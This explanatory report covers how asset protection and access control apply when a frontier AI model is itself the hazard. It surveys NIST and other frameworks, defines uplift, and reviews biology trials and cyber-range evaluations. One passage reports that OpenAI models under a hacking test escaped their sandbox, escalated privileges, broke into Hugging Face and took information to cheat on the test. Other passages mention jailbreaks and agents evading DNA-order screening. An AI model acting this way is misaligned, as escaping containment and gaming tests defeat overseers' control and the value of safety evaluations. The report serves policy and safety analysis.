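# When the protected AI system is itself the hazard: what asset protection and access control mean for models with dangerous capabilities

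## What does it mean for a protected system to be the danger?

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from people who would steal, alter or disable them. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, need it as much as any other company does, but ordinary cybersecurity does little to prevent harm from customers' use of the models. Some of these models can help a person make a weapon or break into a network while working as designed, on secure servers, for a customer whose account is in good standing.

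Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, intruders enter a hospital's network through an unpatched server and copy its patient database, and the hospital finds out when the records turn up for sale. In the second, a man with a paid chatbot subscription is trying to make a toxic agent at home and has been stuck on one step for weeks. The chatbot explains his mistake and he gets past it, without anyone having breached the company's systems.

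Security staff have standard terms for describing the hospital's loss. The database is an *asset*. In the broadest definition listed by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an asset is anything that has value to a person or organization. Software and capabilities count too. A *threat* is anything that could harm the asset. It is often an adversary, which ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, defines as any individual, group, organization or government that carries out or intends harmful activities. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that the threat can exploit, in this case the unpatched server.

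The term *hazard* belongs to a different field, the engineering of dangerous machinery and materials. A hazard can cause harm by its own properties, whether or not anyone has attacked it. A tank of chlorine is an asset to the water company that owns it and a hazard to the people nearby. The patient database is not a hazard as long as it stays where it belongs, but the chatbot is both an asset and a hazard.

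A breach is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004), the NIST standard that US agencies use to rate their own systems, bases the rating on the harm an agency would suffer from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. It defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorized disclosure of information, a loss of integrity as its improper modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as the disruption of access or use.

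The hospital has lost confidentiality, since strangers now hold its records. At the chatbot company, nobody has read the company's secrets without permission or tampered with the model or its answers, and the service never went down. The problem is that the answer was correct. The case also isn't a compromise as defined in *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), because that definition requires both a violation of a system's security policy and the unauthorized disclosure, modification or destruction of sensitive information.

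These definitions fit the case only if they are strained. The company presumably forbids weapons work in its terms of service, so the man's use was in some sense unauthorized, which is on Ross and Swanson's list. A developer that trains its model to withhold certain instructions has also restricted information, so extracting them looks a little like disclosure. This argument is stronger if the man used a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its restrictions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from a unit inside NIST, partly supports it by defining unauthorized access to include bypassing measures "designed to prevent access to the model itself". But the subscriber had paid for access to the model, and in the plain version of the case, where he asks and the chatbot answers, he bypassed no safeguards.

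The two cases also harm different people. The theft hurts the hospital and the patients whose records it held. The chatbot's answer does the company no harm that day, and whoever the man poisons may never have heard of the company.

### Security and safety

Engineers of aircraft controls and nuclear plants had words for this difference long before chatbots existed. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the classical usage, in which safety concerns "the possibly harmful impact of the system on its environment" and security concerns "harmful impact of the environment on the system". By this usage, the hospital had a security failure and the chatbot company had a safety failure.

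AI researchers use "safety" more loosely, for almost any harm, as Bloomfield and Rushby note. The ambiguity is worse in Chinese. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, points out that Chinese engineers write *anquan* for both safety and security and must work out the difference from context each time. He gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker bypasses the signature check on software updates and changes the car's perception thresholds. Reviewers who see only an "anquan problem" may recheck the hazard analysis and never ask for a threat model. Zhao adds that safety equipment, such as a remote diagnostic port or an emergency maintenance password, can also weaken security by giving attackers a new way in.

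In Zhao's survey of standards, the closest to the chatbot case is ISO 21448, which is for road vehicles. It covers harm from a car in which nothing has broken, caused by a limit in the car's performance or by misuse its makers could have foreseen. The car industry therefore already accepts that a working product can be the source of danger. But the misuse the standard covers is mostly careless, whereas the man with the toxic agent acts deliberately.

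His intent matters under a competing definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. By that definition, the chatbot case is a security matter, since the man meant to do what he did. The British government has moved toward the same usage. It founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a focus on national security and criminal misuse.

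Neither usage is wrong, but the direction of harm is a more useful guide than intent for deciding what to protect from what. The test of intent groups a malicious subscriber with a burglar, although the burglar has to break in and the subscriber already has access. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the rogue user as a safety problem, because they include harms that people outside the system start among those its designers must consider.

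Safety is a property of a system together with its surroundings, so a component is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. For this reason, the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and evaluates software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. The developer of a general-purpose AI model seldom knows where customers will use it, and so cannot easily carry out the first steps of a classical hazard analysis, which require a description of the system's surroundings.

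### The model as an asset

A trained AI model consists of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, which can be stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so the weights are the asset that developers guard most closely.

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They have *hosted access*, which means they type into an app or their software sends requests through a programming interface, and the model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud provider. Some developers release the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*.

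Hosted access lets a developer place *safeguards* between the model and the user, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. Filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers, so a copy run elsewhere doesn't have them. The copy keeps its refusal training, but that is a weak safeguard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observed in its 2025 draft that models trained to decline a harmful request would often comply once someone reworded it.

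Developers cannot simply remove a model's dangerous knowledge, because much of it is *dual use*, meaning it also has benign uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. The Institute's draft applies the term "dual-use foundation model" to large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model stays in that class even if its developer ships it with safeguards, because the classification depends on what the model can do, not on what it has been trained to decline.

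The danger a model poses depends on who is using it as well as on what it can do. Carter Musheno's 2026 guide for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". He compares the money, skill, materials, laboratory and accomplices that a person or group already has to a ladder, and the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for them to a gate. A model can add rungs to the ladder. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply centrifuges, so the explanation may help a state with a civilian nuclear industry but does not help someone working in a garage.

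*Uplift* is how much a model helps a person cause harm beyond what the other tools available to that person would allow. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls the same comparison marginal risk. The same answer from the same model can give different people very different amounts of uplift. An expert who already knew it gets none, and neither does a novice with no equipment. The subscriber in the second case gets a great deal, because he had most of what he needed and was missing one step. How much uplift current models give has to be measured by experiment, and the results differ by field and kind of task.

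### Three routes from the model to the world

A dangerous capability can leave a developer's control, or do its damage without leaving, in three ways.

Theft of a model's weights is a breach of confidentiality in the ordinary sense, but publication by the developer is not, because the developer has authorized the disclosure. The result for the public is similar in both cases because strangers can run the model beyond the reach of the developer's filters and monitoring. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that once weights are widely available, developers' options to withdraw the model or prevent further sharing are "severely limited".

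An authorized user may misuse the model without moving the weights, as the subscriber did. Besides paying customers, authorized users include partner companies and the developer's own staff, who may work with less restricted versions. For models with severe enough risks, the Institute suggests that developers log their employees' interactions with the model and let nobody use it alone.

A model may also do harm without anyone asking it to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal test of their hacking ability had escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. By OpenAI's preliminary account, as Musheno relates it, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves greater privileges and moved across systems until they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they obtained information that helped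 them cheat on the test. For Hugging Face this was a familiar kind of security failure, but the intruders were the models that OpenAI's own security was meant to protect.

These routes can combine. A thief who takes the weights will presumably want to use them, and a model that acts on its own could in principle be running on someone else's hardware after a leak. The routes still need separate treatment because the measures that close one may leave the others open, just as perfect security for the weights would not have hindered the subscriber.

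Musheno argues that a model can be dangerous without being *misaligned*, a term he uses for models that do not behave as their developers and users intended. Such a model may, for example, obediently help a malicious user. A misaligned model may also pose little danger, if it breaks rules in an effort to be helpful but has no capability that could do serious damage. The July incident was alarming because the models were good at breaking into systems and also pursued a goal their operators had not intended.

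The distinction holds, but it has a weakness. "Developers and users" usually want the same thing, except in cases of misuse, when they want opposite things. If the developer trained the chatbot to refuse and it explained the step anyway, the model did what the user intended but not what the developer intended, and one could call that a small misalignment. The distinction still holds for any model whose developer trained it to do as users ask and never taught it which requests to refuse.

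### The six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework

A company that wants a standard way to organize the protection of its assets may well start with the Cybersecurity Framework, or CSF, a voluntary guide that NIST (2024) published in version 2.0. It sorts the work into six functions:

- Govern: leaders set the strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk, and monitor them.
- Identify: staff establish what assets and suppliers the organization has and what risks come with them.
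- Protect: staff secure those assets, for example through access control, training and data security.
- Detect: staff find and analyze possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: staff act on an incident they have detected and contain its effects.
- Recover: staff restore the assets and operations that the incident affected.

NIST expects organizations to carry out the first four continuously and to keep the last two ready at all times. It intends all six to apply to both AI systems and older technology. The hospital could use the list as written. At the chatbot company, staff looking for an attack or a compromise on the evening the man got his answer would have found neither, and they would have had nothing to restore.

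## What do cybersecurity frameworks count as a risk?

NIST's definitions mostly settle whether the chatbot company's security staff read the CSF too narrowly or whether harm of this kind falls outside what cybersecurity frameworks define as a risk. The definitions cover harm to a broad range of parties, but only when it comes about in a narrow set of ways.

### Risk, impact and incident

Ross and Swanson's standard counts harm to individuals as well as harm to the agency's operations and assets. Deaths can justify a rating of high, the top of three levels.

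NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) goes further. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, including harm to individuals, other organizations or the whole nation. A company following the guide would therefore have to count a poisoning across town, but only if it began with a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, because the guide ties the security risks of information systems to those losses.

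The subscriber's case meets most of this definition. The company can estimate how likely a customer is to try to make a toxic agent, and the death of a stranger is harm to an individual. But no breach connects the attempt to the death, because the model answered a customer on a system that was working normally. If the man had instead run a stolen copy of the model at home, the same answer and death would have resulted from a breach, and the guide would cover them.

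In the CSF, NIST already acknowledges a similar gap for privacy, noting that people can suffer privacy harm without any cybersecurity incident, simply because an organization processed their data as planned. NIST has a separate framework for these privacy harms.

The identity and access outcomes in the CSF's Protect function aim to limit access to authorized users, services and hardware, in proportion to the risk of *unauthorized* access. The subscriber passes every check because the company knows who he is, his password is his own, and his plan entitles him to send questions. The principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access that a task requires, comes closer to addressing the problem. It works well for files and systems, which an administrator can open one by one, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, where all of the model's knowledge is available through a single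 text box.

A definition in US federal law is harder to reconcile with the claim that cybersecurity ignores such cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, quotes it in a footnote. Under this definition, an event is a cybersecurity incident if it jeopardizes confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority. An event also qualifies if it violates the law, a security policy or procedure, or an "acceptable use" policy, even without a breach. Terms of service that forbid weapons work are very like an acceptable use policy, and the subscriber broke them, so his question was a cybersecurity incident if the definition is read literally.

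This would let the security team open a file on the man and close his account. But whether there was an incident would depend on the company's terms, and the definition does not distinguish a toxic agent from a student's forbidden essay. Congress also wrote it for the information security of federal agencies, where an acceptable use policy is mainly a set of rules for staff. The agencies themselves read it more narrowly, explaining in the same footnote that a system or information is the *target* of a cybersecurity incident. They use a different term for incidents in which an AI system is the source.

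### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has begun to adapt the CSF to AI. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is a "community profile", which prioritizes the CSF's outcomes for a particular context. Its intended readers include organizations that buy AI systems and those that develop them, such as frontier developers.

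Megas and colleagues place considerations beyond cybersecurity outside the profile's scope. That excludes the man with the toxic agent, because he doesn't attack computers. The profile is more likely to cover a customer who uses a model for hacking. Suppose the intruders who copied the hospital's database had paid for the same chatbot and used it to find their way in. Each of the profile's three focus areas bears on this case differently.

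**Secure** is about protecting AI systems, their supply chains, and the data and infrastructure they depend on, which would include a developer's model weights. Its examples are mostly of organizations that use AI in their own work, such as restaurants forecasting demand, insurers setting premiums and power grids balancing loads. In their introduction, Megas and colleagues note that AI can make mistakes, give confident wrong answers, leak sensitive data and be manipulated by attackers. These problems differ from a model giving a correct answer to a hostile customer. The closest protection under Secure is against adversarial inputs, which would be relevant if the intruders had needed a jailbreak.

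**Defend** covers using AI to improve an organization's own defenses, for example by sorting security alerts or spotting unusual user behavior. A developer could use the same tools on its customers' accounts and might well catch the intruders that way, but Megas and colleagues present them as a way to find attacks on the organization that runs them.

**Thwart** comes closest, since its subject is attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues write that such attackers may find exploitable weaknesses sooner and move faster, and that AI could end up "uplifting previously unsophisticated bad actors". Researchers on misuse describe the hazard in nearly the same words. But Thwart concerns what organizations can do to strengthen their own systems. The hospital would find this useful, and the developer would learn how to withstand attacks that its own model may be assisting. As the draft describes it,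 the focus area does not cover how to keep the model from assisting attackers.

The rest of the draft is mostly tables, one for each CSF function, that set considerations for the three focus areas beside the framework's existing outcomes. The Protect table therefore starts from the same identity and access outcomes that the subscriber satisfied. A developer could achieve all of them while the intruders used its model as paying customers. NIST is also writing a companion series of security controls for AI systems. Its planned use cases are adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and using AI agents, so it too is mostly about organizations that use AI.

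This is an early draft, and the gap could narrow. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether the descriptions of the focus areas had missed anything, and took comments until January 30, 2026. NIST said it would release an initial public draft later that year. In March 2026, NIST's publication page for the draft still listed only the December 2025 version.

### NIST AI 800-1

Eleven months before that draft, another part of NIST, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, had written guidance on the problem that the Cyber AI Profile leaves out. The guideline, NIST AI 800-1, was then in its second draft. It covers the deliberate misuse of models to harm public safety or national security, with weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery as examples. It does not cover accidents or the many smaller, specialized models that people can also misuse.

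The Institute sets seven objectives for developers:

1. *Identify potential misuse risk.* Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, using evidence from similar models already in use. It also draws up threat profiles. Each one identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, where in the chain the model would help, and what the harm would be.
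2. *Plan to manage misuse risk.* The developer matches safeguards to the capabilities it expects and budgets time and resources for them.
3. *Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary).* The developer keeps intruders and disloyal insiders away from the model, its weights and anything else that would let someone re-create it.
4. *Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments.* The developer tests dangerous capabilities and has a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to get past the safeguards.
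5. *Mitigate misuse risk before deployments.* The developer bases its decision to release the model on evidence that the safeguards work.
6. *Monitor and respond to misuse.* The work continues after release, when real customers have the model.
7. *Disclose misuse risk management practices.* The developer shares how it manages these risks.

Only the third objective is traditional access protection, and it is the only one with "if necessary" in its title. A company ordinarily guards a file because the file is valuable to the company, but under AI 800-1 the developer first assesses whether unauthorized access would create or significantly increase the risk of misuse. If the model could do little harm no matter who had it, the objective gives no reason to protect it, however much it cost to train. The developer would presumably protect it anyway for commercial reasons.

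The Institute recommends that developers build a model whose safety depends on confidentiality only after they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access. If they learn that the risk has grown, it recommends that they adjust the work or halt it until they have the risk under control.

AI 800-1 overlaps somewhat with ordinary security. Planning under its second objective includes information security where appropriate, and monitoring for misuse resembles the CSF's Detect function. The two documents differ mainly in what they treat as the threat. In AI 800-1, the threat actor is someone who uses the model and may never attack it. This report later considers how far the CSF's six functions can be extended to cover a hazardous model.

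In a footnote, the Institute explicitly distinguishes unauthorized *access*, generally an intrusion by someone with no right to be in the system, from unauthorized *use*, in which someone with legitimate access uses the system for a forbidden purpose. Its two examples of unauthorized use are jailbreaking a model and violating its terms of service. This weakens the argument that a jailbreak is a kind of breach, since the draft that partly supports that argument classifies jailbreaks as unauthorized use rather than unauthorized access.

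This distinction makes the subscriber easier to place. A threat profile might describe a lone person with some equipment and a gap in his knowledge of chemistry. Testing would show whether the model can fill such gaps, and the company would then decide what safeguards the model needs. If he got past them, monitoring might detect him. The Institute also extends the work beyond the developer to cloud companies that store weights, platforms that host models, and firms that build applications on someone else's model. The last group matters if the subscriber's chatbot came from a small company that rents its model from a larger one.

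The Institute acknowledges that none of this guarantees the man will fail. Few techniques exist for testing whether safeguards would hold up under real conditions. Tests of the model can mislead in either direction, because good performance on an easy-to-run benchmark may not carry over to a more realistic trial, and a developer may lack the expertise or classified knowledge to recognize a dangerous result. The guidelines are also voluntary, and they leave each developer to weigh the risk against its own tolerance.

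Another weakness is that the document is an unfinished draft from an earlier administration. NIST (2025) released this second draft on January 15, 2025 and took comments until March 15. The draft rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after the release. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of technology policy, listed the processing of comments as the latest step. The draft seems to have stalled there, though developers can still follow it.

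### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST also covers misuse, though less thoroughly, in a finished framework, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023. It is voluntary, like the CSF, and addresses harm to people, organizations and ecosystems even when no breach has occurred. It covers adversarial use, abuse and misuse of a model under resilience.

The Generative AI Profile, a companion document from July 2024, is more specific and lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. One is easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is almost exactly the subscriber's case. Another is information security, which includes both a lower barrier to hacking, as with the hospital's intruders, and attacks on the AI system itself. NIST has therefore at least once put harm done with an AI system and harm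 done to it under a single label.

NIST has therefore addressed the hazard, but in the AI RMF rather than the CSF. Megas and colleagues explain that the AI RMF deals broadly with the responsible use of AI and refers readers to the CSF for cybersecurity. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends using the AI RMF and its Generative AI Profile alongside AI 800-1, and for risks that AI 800-1 leaves out. A developer would need to adopt the AI RMF as well as the CSF to have the subscriber on its list of risks, and would still get much less detail on what to do about him than AI 800-1 provides.

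The AI RMF remains in place. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed it after an update in September 2026, along with a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The page's title reflects a recent executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directs agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". In these documents the term includes ordinary AI systems far short of what researchers usually mean by superintelligence.

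### Misuse between two kinds of incident

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "SI control incident" for cases in which AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own, take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's rules or security measures. The July break-in at Hugging Face looks like a clear example. The term fills part of the gap in the older definition, but it does not cover misuse, because the agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed it. Their examples of instructed actions are those directed by a planted backdoor or by hostile text that an agent reads while working, and actions ordered by a malicious customer seem to belong in the same category.

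Suppose again that the hospital's intruders were customers of the chatbot company, and that this time they had the model break in for them. The hospital has had a cybersecurity incident, but the company has not, at least if an incident must target the company's own systems. Nor has the company had a control incident, because the model did what its user told it to. When the subscriber makes his toxic agent, no one has had a cybersecurity incident, unless breaching the company's terms counts as one.

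NIST's incident-response guidance may eventually cover harms from AI systems as well as attacks on them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announced a report on a May meeting that drew more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and may split the AI material in two, according to MeriTalk's trade-press article *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would deal with cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would deal with misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

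Grouping misuse with malfunction would be awkward because they call for different responses. After a malfunction, engineers can look for a fault and repair it. The subscriber's chatbot has no such fault, and the urgent tasks would be to cut off his access, work out what he had learned and decide whom to warn.

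## How much do working models help people who want to do harm?

Researchers can't directly test how much a chatbot helps someone like the subscriber, because they would have to recruit people who want to make toxic agents and let them try. They run safer experiments instead and argue about how far the results apply to real attackers.

Researchers measure uplift by comparing how often people succeed at a task with the model to how often similar people succeed without it, usually with only the internet. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the *risk ratio*. If one person in ten finishes a task with a search engine and two in ten finish it with a model, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

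### Knowledge tests, controlled trials and simulated networks

The cheapest way to measure this help is to ask the model questions and score its answers. For example, a question might ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Researchers often give the same test to human experts, and frontier models already outscore experts on several biology benchmarks. But experts write these tests in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a beginner may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong. A written test can't show whether someone can physically carry out the instructions in an answer.

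In a controlled trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, set both groups the same tasks and compare the results. This measures uplift directly, but it is expensive, and slow enough that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. The volunteers also work on harmless substitute tasks and lack an attacker's motives or money.

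To test a model's hacking ability, researchers can build a simulated computer network, called a *cyber range*, for the model to attack without human help. To succeed, the model has to get a long series of steps right in order, which a question-and-answer test doesn't measure. Because no human attacker takes part, the results show what the model can do alone but not how much it would help a person. They also don't show how the model would fare against defenders unless the builders include some who watch the network and react.

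### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The volunteers worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

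All 153 participants first had four hours of training in using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

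Nobody taught the volunteers any laboratory technique. They received a goal for each task and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones, and they could make as many attempts as time allowed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the work began. They consulted their two funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

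The main measure was whether people completed all three tasks at the core of the process: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79. Nine successes are far too few to show that the models lowered people's chances. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit models that cut people's chances by three quarters about as well as models that more than doubled them.

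Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would finish. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In both groups, far fewer people finished than predicted. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a model that truly doubled the odds of success.

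Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that an LLM makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An effect much above 2.6 is unlikely, at least for these models and this kind of user, but the LLM may have no effect. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered.

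Some smaller results also favor the LLM group, which did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is relevant to the subscriber, who had already done most of the work and was stuck at one point. A model that moves more people further along could change how many finish in a year, even if it doesn't change how many finish in eight weeks.

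The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The volunteers did not have to set up a laboratory, buy materials or join the steps into one continuous process, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks. But a determined person would have more than eight weeks and might use the model better than the volunteers did. Two in five people in the LLM group never uploaded a picture to the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

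### Lack of skill or bad advice

People have offered two explanations for the result. One is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain only through practice and no chatbot can supply. The volunteers' opinions fit this explanation fairly well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, and the LLM group's confidence in the models fell over the weeks. The other explanation is that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

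In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested the second explanation against the trial's records. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a research institute, they read the volunteers' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, picking the right materials from a list. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, which made poor manual skill look like the problem.

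The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with others, then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 of the 60 used wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used a wrong method. That left only 29 people in a position to succeed at the hands-on part. Twelve of them did, which is 41% of the 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

The 41% is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. Still, bad advice seems to account for a fair share of the failures, and the advice is improving. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better than the older models did. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. As of November 2026,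 no laboratory trial had tested that year's models, so the best available figure for hands-on work comes from models more than a year old.

Another SecureBio team is more skeptical that tacit knowledge is a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic skills, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard. This is expert judgment, and it fits poorly with a trial in which more than nine in ten people failed to complete the core tasks. But one result from the trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it.

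### Biology on a computer

The results are quite different when the whole task is done on a computer. In February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues from Oxford, Berkeley and SecureBio published a study that, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, tested whether LLMs let novices do better than they could with the internet alone. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports what is evidently the study's result, that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

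That is about three times the laboratory estimate of 1.4, but it is a ratio of correct answers, while the laboratory estimate is a ratio of finished experiments. Being four times as accurate at analysis does not make a person four times as likely to produce a virus. The gap does suggest that hands-on work remains a real obstacle for novices, and that a model helps most with choosing, planning and analyzing. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues did not find this pattern in their trial, but they could look for it only in the cell-growing task and had few participants with much experience.

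The review also cites work in which current frontier models accurately guided a user through recovering live poliovirus. AI agents outperformed the median human expert on some computer-based tasks, including evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Earlier controlled studies had found little sign that general-purpose models added much to what a person could learn online.

All of this evidence is about biology, while the subscriber's toxic agent is a chemistry problem. The numbers may not transfer, since the skills, materials and equipment differ. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has included chemistry in its research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a test of how much chemistry a model knows doesn't show whether people get further with the model than without it, and Hong's trial has no well-known counterpart in chemistry.

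### A developer's finding about Mythos 5

Developers test their models before release and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

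This need not contradict Hong's trial, in which models made no detectable difference, because the people involved are different. A well-resourced group already has laboratories, materials and trained staff, so it can act on good advice at once, whereas Hong's volunteers struggled with the basics. Mythos 5 is also about a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that mistakes common in 2025 had since disappeared. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, even for novices using the older models.

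Anthropic's two statements are also compatible, because CB-2 is about *novel* weapons. A model can save a capable group months of work on something specialists already understand without enabling the group to create something new. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 offers more than a little help, even though it stayed below the threshold.

Anthropic's finding is harder to check than the trial. Hong and colleagues published their counts, their statistical plan and the weaknesses of their design, and Rodriguez and colleagues could re-examine the records and disagree. A developer's conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold combines many tests, some of which it can't publish safely, with a judgment about how much help is too much. The developer also has commercial reasons to release the model, although a company that admits to significant uplift is at least not hiding it.

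### Simulated networks

Models can carry out hacking tasks themselves, as well as explain how to do them. AISI has tested this since 2023, first by probing models in chat and later with capture-the-flag challenges, isolated puzzles that require a model to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

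Real break-ins combine many such steps, so AISI built The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026), much as the hospital's intruders did. AISI estimates that the attack would take human professionals 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

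In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed. A safety decision based on tests of one version can therefore go out of date before the developer releases anything under a new name.

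AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends. These figures are rough because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and measured human times for just over a third of the tasks. It also capped how much text each model could process, which makes scores comparable but understates what the models can do. The newest models solved nearly all the tasks, so AISI could no longer use the test to find their limit.

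AISI therefore built harder ranges. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI gave it stronger protections than The Last Ones and did not deliberately build in a route for an attacker to find. The models were given a goal and administrative control of the network's research section, but no further guidance.

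AISI's published results on the three ranges are as follows.

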